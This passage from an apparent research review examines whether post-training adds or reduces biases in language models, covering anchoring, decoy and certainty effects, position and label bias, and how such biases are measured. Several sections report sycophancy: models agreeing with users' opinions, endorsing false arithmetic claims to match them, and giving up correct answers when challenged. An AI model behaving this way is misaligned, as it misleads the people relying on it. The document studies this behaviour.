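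Kraishan also tested whether longer reasoning helped, by asking for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens. The models often ignored these limits or stayed far below them. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model used more than 1,000 even at a setting of zero. Only Claude's reasoning length changed in a way that allows a useful comparison. Its average rose from zero to 620 tokens, and its biases did not shrink. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and, with so few items, could be due to chance.

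Differences between the tasks partly explain why these studies disagree. An MMLU question has a right answer that a model can often work out without using the order of the options. The decisions in Kraishan's study have no right answer for the model to check its first impression against. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions the models knew little about, so extra reasoning has few facts to work with. In a negotiation, the buyer has its own target price as a fixed reference point, and a warning identifies which number to distrust.

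The measures also differ. Li and colleagues' accuracy gap measures whether position changes how often a model is right, and it can vary little when accuracy is near perfect. Kraishan's score counts any change in a judgment, even one against the expected direction, and random variation between samples raises it. The score also gives anchoring no more weight than loss aversion, where the average change was more than three times as large, so the overall result is compatible with some reduction in anchoring. Anchoring in Kraishan's study was weakest in Qwen3's reasoning model and strongest in Claude without thinking, but five items are too few to tell whether reasoning caused the difference.

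## The view that post-training adds biases

Post-training teaches a model to respond to what its user writes. Some researchers argue that this also makes the model easier to sway, because mistaken opinions and misleading examples appear in the prompt just as legitimate requests do. On this view, post-training adds biases that the base model lacked or showed only weakly.

### Agreement with the user

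The debate began with questions of opinion in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). In its prompts, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view on philosophy, politics or language research. The model chooses between two answers, one of which fits the user's beliefs, so a model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the results, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. Agreement also rose with model size.

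*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. On questions without a correct answer, agreement with the user rose with model size and instruction tuning. Sycophantic models also endorsed plainly false addition statements to match the user's opinion, even when they could identify the statements as wrong.

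The finding about base models did not hold in a test of OpenAI's models. The blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on them in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with the user. One possible reason for the different results is that the model Perez and colleagues tested before RLHF was not a pure base model. It may already have been fine-tuned somewhat to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

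Researchers can now follow the behaviour through training because some developers publish their intermediate checkpoints. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The first repeats the opinion questions. The second challenges correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The third measures how often the model, when asked for advice, validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

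| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
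| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The base models agreed with the user's opinion well over half the time, which supports Perez and colleagues. Post-training raised that rate by about 20 points and increased flattery in advice even more. But all three models gave up fewer correct answers after post-training, so it did not increase every kind of sycophancy.

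Researchers have usually blamed preference training, because human raters often prefer responses that agree with them. In these models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase came before preference training. The largest increase from that point on, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Human preferences could still be an indirect cause. Yang and colleagues note that other companies' models generated much of the instruction data, and that those models had gone through preference training.

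The rebuttal results conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who had models answer a multiple-choice question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers, and every post-trained version abandoned more correct answers than its base model. In Tülu 3, the checkpoint after instruction tuning abandoned correct answers most often, and DPO reduced the rate. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong letter, post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed 12–52% of their answers.

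Yang and colleagues' rebuttals include reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues' are bare objections. A base model may follow an argument even if a bare objection has little effect on it. Yang and colleagues also used a language model to judge free-form replies, and base models produced many malformed ones. Yao and colleagues' result is therefore the clearer evidence on bare objections, although it comes from only three base models.

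### Biases known from human decisions

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) extended the argument beyond sycophancy. They adapted three classic psychology experiments, each with a control question and a version that tends to mislead people.

- The *decoy effect* is a change in preference between two products when a third, clearly inferior one joins them. In one example, the choice is between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The decoy is a phone that is worse than the second in both price and quality but not worse than the first in both. It tends to make people favour the second.
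- The *certainty effect* is an excessive preference for a sure gain. The control offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The other version multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Under standard decision theory the preference should stay the same, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.
- *Belief bias* is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but it looks better than the same argument about invented objects.

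The bias score is the share of responses that choose a target option in the misleading version, minus the share that choose it in the control. For belief bias, the target is the correct verdict, so the score is how much more often the model is right when the believability of the conclusion points to the correct verdict than when the objects are invented. A score of 0 means no difference, and the maximum is 1. In the table, text-davinci-002 is instruction-tuned, and text-davinci-003 is also trained with RLHF.

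| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy favouring the dearer product | Decoy favouring the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
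| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in every model family, often from near zero. The decoy effect was less consistent, and Flan-T5 moved in the opposite direction to the human pattern when the decoy favoured the more expensive product.

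However, some of the base models may have scored near zero because they could not do the task. A base model that calls every argument valid, for example, would score exactly zero for belief bias, since its verdicts would be the same for diamonds and invented objects. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two kinds of model differently, which could account for some of the difference in bias. They took the most likely of a fixed set of answers from base models, but read the text that the tuned models wrote.

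### Seven cues in five model families

Gupta and colleagues make the most direct comparison of cue-following before and after post-training in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested the base and released versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from four collections. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Both versions of each model received identical prompts, with chat formatting.

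Gupta and colleagues count a flip only if the model was right without the cue and then chose the wrong letter the cue pointed to. If the model was right both times, they count it as having *resisted*. They leave out all other cases, such as a switch to some other letter.

| Model | Base: flips out of flipped + resisted | Tuned: flips out of flipped + resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
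| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral-7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude from raw counts that four of the five base models almost never follow cues. These counts exaggerate the difference between base and tuned models, because a model can flip only on questions it first answers correctly, and the base models answered far fewer correctly. Mistral's base model has 1.7% as many flips as its tuned version, but its flip rate is about 13% of the tuned version's. The difference in rates is still large in all four families.

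Six of the seven cues have enough data for a comparison. The next table shows the lowest and highest flip rates among the five tuned models, calculated in the same way, and the rates for Qwen2.5 before and after post-training.

| Cue | What the prompt adds | Five tuned models | Qwen2.5, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user says they think a wrong option is right | 13–43% | 25% → 13% |
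| Earlier answer | A fake assistant turn has already chosen a wrong option | 28–99% | 95% → 28% |
| Distracting fact | A true but irrelevant statement points to a wrong option | 7–63% | 31% → 14% |
| Distracting argument | A plausible argument that does not address the question | 47–78% | 92% → 67% |
| Wrong examples | Solved examples have wrong answers | 12–64% | 45% → 12% |
| Word pattern | In the examples, questions ending in "squares" share an answer letter | 27–65% | 41% → 27% |

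The seventh cue uses examples that can lead the model to judge a bet by its outcome. It draws on only one small set of questions.

Post-training made Qwen2.5 less likely to follow each of these cues. Gupta and colleagues treat it as an outlier and suggest that the instruction-style text in its pretraining data may be responsible. If so, the base model would already have learned some assistant-like behavior. That could explain why it followed the cues before post-training, but not why it followed them less afterward.

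### What the base models' resistance means

The other four base models may have resisted because their answers hardly depended on the questions. A base model that answers "A" to everything in a chat format gets some questions right by luck, and it counts as perfectly resistant because no cue ever changes its answer. The results on the seventh cue hint at this, since the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 each resisted exactly 81 times and never flipped. Four unrelated models would be unlikely to get identical scores by answering the questions themselves, but they would if each gave one fixed letter that happened to be right 81 times. In that case, a strong label bias would have made them look resistant to the cue.

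OLMo-2 shows that a model with a low flip rate can also change many of its answers in ways that do not follow the cue. Gupta and colleagues report that its base model flipped to the letter suggested by the cue on 5.3% of all the questions it first answered correctly, including those on which it later moved to some other letter. Its 280 flips therefore imply about 5,300 initially correct answers. Since 3,427 of those stayed the same, about 30% must have changed to a letter that was neither correct nor suggested by the cue.

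Base models often follow cues in plain-text prompts, which suit them better than a chat layout. Yao and colleagues tested three of the four apparently immune base models (Llama, Mistral and OLMo-2) by measuring the log-odds after the word "Answer:". Each suggestion raised the log-odds of the option it named in all three models. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the base models changed their answers more often than their post-trained versions did.

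Yao and colleagues also compared each suggestion with the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is X". In base models, the user's opinion or a professor's statement moved the log-odds by about one unit more than the neutral sentence did. This extra shift grew to two to four units in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but barely changed in Llama. The base models therefore already gave weight to opinions, and post-training increased that weight in three of the families, although sharpening would also enlarge these shifts.

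Because behaviour alone could mislead, Gupta and colleagues also examined the tuned models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. For each cue, they recorded a model's activations at the last position of the prompt, averaged them over the flipped cases, and subtracted the average over the resisted cases to get a direction in activation space. They then tested whether this direction could distinguish flipped from resisted cases in a collection of questions they had left out. They report AUROC, the probability that a random flipped case scores higher than a random resisted one, where 0.5 is chance. The averages for the five tuned models ranged from 0.69 to 0.82.

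The direction also affects behaviour, since subtracting it from the activations restored the right answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The direction differs between cues. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both pull a model towards a stated letter, but their directions are only loosely related in most of the models and are partly opposed in Llama.

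Most base models had too few flips to compute a direction this way, so Gupta and colleagues used the tuned model's labels. They gave the base model the same prompts, sorted its activations by whether the *tuned* model had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the two groups could be told apart. Because some difference would appear even without a cue if the tuned model tends to flip on harder questions, they repeated the test with the cue removed and subtracted the result.

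| Cue type (four families, without Qwen2.5) | Tuned model | Base model, with cue | Base model, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models show a clear trace of a suggested answer but almost none of the other cues. Gupta and colleagues estimate that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold, but the measurements behind this estimate aren't equivalent. They subtract the effect of question difficulty for base models, but compare tuned models only with random directions.

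The probe also detects only differences between the questions on which the tuned model flipped and those on which it resisted, so it would miss a cue that moved the base model by the same amount on every question. The weak signal shows that the base model's activations don't predict the tuned model's flips, but it doesn't measure how much the cue moves the base model.

In OLMo-2, most of the change came before preference training, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. The direction found after instruction tuning was nearly as predictive as the one in the released model (0.755 against 0.759), and the two directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in a chat format, so the rise in flip rate includes the effect of giving usable answers.

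### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. All three had worked on *Instructed to Bias*, and Itzhak led both studies. This time they asked whether a tuned model's biases come from its instruction data or from the pretrained model.

Comparing two released models cannot show whether biases come from the pretrained model or the instruction data, because the models usually differ in both. The study therefore trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 (used for OLMo) and Flan (used for T5). It trained each combination three times with different random seeds. If the data determined the biases, OLMo and T5 should become similar after training on Flan. If the pretrained model determined them, the OLMo versions should resemble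 one another whichever collection they were trained on.

The researchers measured 32 biases, including anchoring and framing, and treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They then tested different groupings of these points with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the others. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An automatic clustering method applied to more detailed scores also separated OLMo from T5, with two exceptions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on either Tulu-2 or a third collection, ShareGPT, showed the same pattern.

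This is good evidence that the pretrained model matters more than the choice between these instruction sets. But the groups overlap a great deal, since 0.104 is close to zero. "Pretraining" here also includes differences in size and architecture. To save computing time, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the instruction data's influence.

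The swap and *Instructed to Bias* reach different conclusions mainly because they address different questions. *Instructed to Bias* measured how much bias appears when a base model is tuned, while the swap examined why tuned models differ from one another. Every model in the swap had received instruction tuning, so an effect common to all instruction tuning would not show up in the groups.

Instruction tuning may bring out biases whose form depends on pretraining, which would explain how both findings can hold. In the original models, tuning moved OLMo's and T5's scores away from zero in opposite directions. OLMo's certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, and its belief bias for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32, while T5's scores rose to 0.17 and 0.50. After the swap, most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model.

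### Biases in stated confidence

Most of this evidence is about answers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied probabilities. They gave models 60 scenarios and asked for the chance of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the chance of not passing. The two should add up to 100%. They define a model's skew, in percentage points, as

skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

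and call a positive value optimism. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the skew was zero. The table shows the results for eleven base models and their chat versions.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
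| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training shifted the bias downward in all five Qwen models and upward in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but it is more precise to say that it sets the direction of the change, because the sign stayed the same in five of the eleven pairs. The bias ended up further from zero in six pairs and closer to it in five, so post-training did not reliably add or remove it. Some of the base figures are also weak, because the Llama 3.1 base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and Mistral's did so 11% of the time.

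"Optimism" is a misleading name for this measure. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it is positive when a model overestimates both outcomes. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, even though it rates success as far more likely. A model that gives both 60% scores +20 without favouring either. The measure is closer to the yes/no bias that Huang and Zhang measure, since it shows whether a model gives high probabilities to whatever outcome the question names. On this reading, Meta's post-training increased that tendency in Llama models, while Alibaba's reduced it in Qwen models.

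*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models are too optimistic when they judge research proposals. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B recognized 19.0% of the weak proposals and the instruction-tuned version recognized 19.2%, so instruction tuning does not explain the bias toward accepting weak proposals. Both versions accepted more than 92% of the strong ones. When the prompt demanded harsh judgments, the base model changed more than the tuned one, accepting only 3.4% of the strong proposals, while the tuned model accepted 17.2%.

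Another bias depends on who gives the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six chat models MMLU questions with an answer already filled in, either in the user's message or in the model's own previous turn. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so the models saw the same answers in both conditions.

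| How the model expressed its confidence | Average rise when the answer was its own | Rise for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Confidence in the four options should total 100%, but depending on the method, the total averaged about 135–243% for answers from the user and 198–315% for answers in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this gap *ownership bias*. Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a model that deferred to its user should be more confident in the user's answer. The gap fits the strong effect of fake earlier answers in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, which reached 99% in OLMo-2.

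Besides the speaker, the two conditions differ in layout and wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The study did not measure the ownership effect in base models, so it cannot show that post-training created it. In the study's more general comparison of calibration, instruction tuning raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7.

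### Which cues become stronger

Post-training does not change all cues in the same direction. The table sorts them by its most common effect in the studies so far.

| Cue | Usual effect of post-training | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Stronger | Qwen2.5 flips less; Llama's cue shift barely changes |
| Earlier turns and objections | Stronger | Qwen2.5 with fake earlier answers; argued rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' test |
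| Solved examples in the prompt | Often stronger | Qwen2.5, FLOR and Mistral with some kinds of example |
| Answer labels and order | Often weaker | FLOR; some Japanese models |

The evidence is strongest for opinions, where several methods show that base models already respond and that post-training usually increases the response. For earlier turns, post-training clearly increases the response to bare objections in the few model families with a usable base model. The evidence is weaker for examples. Gupta and colleagues' base models may not have responded to the examples because they did not respond to any part of the question, and Mina and colleagues' film-review results differed between model families.

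Label and order biases have the fewest controlled comparisons. Gupta and colleagues left out position bias because its format did not suit their method. The main evidence is the first-option test by Mina and colleagues, in which tuning helped BLOOM and Mistral but not FLOR. If the untuned models in Gupta and colleagues' study did repeat a fixed letter, they would also show a label bias that post-training reduces.

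One plausible reason for the difference is that opinions, earlier turns and examples often contain useful information. A user may know the answer, and solved examples usually show what the user wants. A model that learns to rely on these cues will do better on most of its training data but worse when an experimenter makes them misleading. The letter beside an option almost never helps, so training rarely rewards a model for relying on it.

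## The view that measurement exaggerates the reduction

Most evidence for smaller biases comes from counting how many answers flip when a cue appears or measuring how far accuracy drops when the correct option moves. Several researchers point out that both measures also fall when a model's knowledge improves, even if its preference for a letter or an anchor stays as strong.

### Margins and sharpening

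Suppose two models both favour 78 over 64 as Gandhi's age at death, and an anchor lowers the log-odds of 78 by 1 in each of them. Only their margins differ. If we count just these two options, the results are:

| Margin | Cue shift | Log-odds with the cue | Probability of 78 | Drop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.55 → 0.31 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.03 | No |

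A flip count finds a bias only in the first model, and total variation distance comes out about eight times as large there.

Sharpening causes a different problem. Suppose a model has a margin of 0.5 and a cue shift of −0.4, and further training multiplies all its log-odds by three.

| | Margin | Cue shift | Log-odds with the cue | Probability of 78 | Drop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.10 | No |
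| After | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.82 → 0.57 | 0.24 | No |

The cue shift has tripled and the drop in probability has more than doubled, but no answer changes. At large margins, sharpening instead shrinks the drop in probability. Tripling the margin of 4 and the cue shift of −1 from the first table reduces the drop from 0.03 to about 0.0001. The same change to a model can therefore move log-odds shifts, probability shifts and flips in different directions.

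Dividing the size of the cue shift by the margin helps with part of this. The ratio is 5 and 0.25 for the two models in the first table, and 0.8 both before and after sharpening in the second. The answer flips when the ratio exceeds 1. Sharpening cannot change the ratio, and the ratio shows how close the cue came to changing the answer, which a flip count does not. But a low ratio can come from a small cue shift or a large margin, so researchers still need to report both. The ratio also becomes very large when the margin is near zero, so its median is more informative than its average.

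Shifts of about this size occur in practice. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measures position bias in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions, with 13 items in each. The reported half-effects (half the difference in log-odds between the two orders) range from 0.17 to 0.88, so swapping two options would move the log-odds by roughly 0.3 to 1.8. That is enough to change the answer to a close question, but not to one with a margin of 4.

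### Two measures of label bias that disagree

Reif and Schwartz showed early on that the choice of measure matters. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks with fixed answer labels. The table shows averages for three of the five models when the prompt included eight solved examples. F1 measures performance, giving every label equal weight.

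| Model | F1, base → tuned | RSD, base → tuned | BiasScore, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.077 → 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.088 → 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.064 → 0.085 |

Tuning lowered RSD, which compares accuracy across labels, in all three models, but raised BiasScore, which measures how far the average probabilities are from even. The larger Llama 2 had a lower RSD than the smaller one both before and after tuning, but its BiasScore was slightly higher before tuning and slightly lower after.

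An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose half the right answers in a test are "yes" and half are "no". A weak model's information adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the right answer, while its preference for "yes" adds 0.4 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The log-odds of "yes" are then 0.7 when "yes" is right and 0.1 when "no" is right. Both are positive, so the model always answers "yes" and its RSD is 1, but its average probability of "yes" is about 0.60, so its BiasScore is 0.10.

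Now suppose that training raises the contribution of information to 3 and the preference for "yes" to 2. The log-odds of "yes" become 5 and −1, so every answer is right and RSD falls to zero. But the average probability of "yes" rises to 0.63 and BiasScore to 0.13. The preference for "yes" is now five times as strong, and RSD has fallen only because the contribution of information has grown even more.

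BiasScore can also be misleading. If sharpening alone multiplied the weak model's 0.3 and 0.4 by three, every answer would stay the same and RSD would remain 1, but BiasScore would rise from 0.10 to 0.23. Reif and Schwartz conclude from the higher scores that subtler forms of bias persist in larger and tuned models, but sharpening could also explain those scores.

Another of their experiments suggests that learning a task is enough to move the two measures in opposite directions. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on just 16 examples of each task, RSD again fell while BiasScore rose. When Reif and Schwartz varied the solved examples in the prompt, performance also correlated more strongly with RSD (−0.74) than with BiasScore (−0.30).

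In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) partly replicated these results on newer models. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes each of Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The larger and the tuned versions usually chose the available labels more evenly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version was less biased and more accurate than the base version on all ten datasets. But Bhatt and Ivanova counted which labels the models chose and did not average the probabilities behind those choices, so their results support the fall in RSD but do not test the rise in BiasScore.

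### How accuracy limits the number of flips

Even a simple count of changed answers depends on accuracy. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once in every position. They count a flip when the model does not choose the same option every time. Only one option is right, so every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. For K options, this gives a limit:

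flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

With four options, a 95% accurate model can flip on at most 20% of questions, and a 99% accurate model on at most 4%. The accuracy gap that Li and colleagues report has the same limit, because the error rates at the four positions add up to four times the average error rate. A very accurate model must therefore have a small gap, however strong its bias toward A when it is uncertain.

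Ok and colleagues also show that a common measure of selection bias is a product of two factors. The measure is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. When every option appears equally often in every position,

spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

where the skew measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall on the letters. Questions that never flip cannot contribute, since their answers land once on each letter. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a two-option test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test have almost the same spread. The large model rarely flips but leans strongly towards one letter when it does, and the small model flips often with a milder lean.

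Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate falls as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95, but the skew is only weakly correlated with accuracy. When more accurate models do change their answers, they can therefore still show a clear preference for certain letters. The arithmetic limit does not fully explain the correlation between flip rate and accuracy, because that correlation also holds where accuracy is too low for the limit to have any effect.

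Flips also tend to occur where the gap between a model's two most probable options is small. In the original order, that gap distinguishes questions that flip from those that don't with a median AUROC of 0.85. In an example from Ok and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chooses A in all four rotations, so it is right only when "heat" is at A. In the other three rotations, "heat" still gets 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, against 56%, 56% and 68% for the option at A. The first two of these answers depend on a difference of only about 0.24 in log-odds. A test that used only the original order would have recorded a correct answer and no bias.

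A model's answers can depend on the order of the options without favouring either position overall. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two studies in which a model called JEV compared pairs of political statements in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner for 8.8% of the pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so random variation between runs explains few of these flips. JEV favoured the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, but the bias was only 0.003 in the second, where the effects of order on different pairs largely cancelled out.

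The accuracy gap can also shrink without a change in the flip rate. When Ok and colleagues divided out each model's estimated letter preference, the average gap fell from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points, but the answers flipped as often as before. Combining the probabilities from an option order and its reverse reduced the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. But it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. A lower flip rate can therefore reflect consistent errors as well as better answers.

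### Tests that are too easy

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested how accuracy affects the chance of detecting position bias. Four commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, answered questions from five MMLU subjects in every possible order of the options, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

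Above that range, models make too few errors to show a pattern. Tamba argues that below it, the general difficulty of the questions hides any pattern. Within the range, the weaker models lost accuracy steadily as the right answer moved from A to D, while some others lost accuracy mainly at D. Tamba places every leading model above the range on standard MMLU and says that a null result there means the bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

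*Bits or permutations?* (2026) applies this range to two small models. The one with 0.6 billion parameters is below the range, and the one with 1.7 billion is in its lower part. The paper makes no claim about stronger models.

The limits of the range are not fixed, however. The 24,000 calls amount to about 50 questions per subject for each model, so at 98% accuracy each order of the options would produce about one error. A larger sample can reveal a smaller bias, and Li and colleagues found gaps of several points even in some of the largest models in a much larger test. The lower limit does not apply to every model either. The base BLOOM models that Mina and colleagues tested strongly preferred the first option while doing little better than chance. The argument is best read as a warning about small samples and easy tests.

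Easy tests are common. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, examined 60 text benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, based on how close the top models' scores were relative to measurement uncertainty. A lack of visible bias on such a test is weak evidence of how the same models would behave on harder questions.

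### Shuffling a law school test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once with the five options in their original order and once with them shuffled. The last two models in the table are much smaller than the others and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, original → shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only after shuffling | Equivalence tests passed |
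|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% → 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% → 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% → 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% → 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% → 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% → 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 2 of 3 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% → 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 0 of 3 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% → 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 0 of 3 |

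An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because the sample is too small. A model instead passes an equivalence test only if the data rule out a difference of 2 percentage points or more in either direction. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every test. Both small models failed every test even though their overall accuracy barely changed, because their answers varied too much to rule out a difference of that size.

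The small models answered 25–30% of the questions correctly in only one of the two orders, split almost evenly between the orders. Ku concludes that these changes were random and not driven by position. If so, the larger models were less noisy than the small ones, but this was not a reduction in position bias, because the study found no position bias in the small models.

The equal numbers are weak evidence for this, however. If a model strongly preferred A, shuffling would move some right answers to A and others away from it, so the gains and losses would roughly balance and overall accuracy would hardly change. The equivalence tests could therefore miss such a preference too. Ku's better evidence is that the letters the models chose did not differ significantly from an even spread in any comparison.

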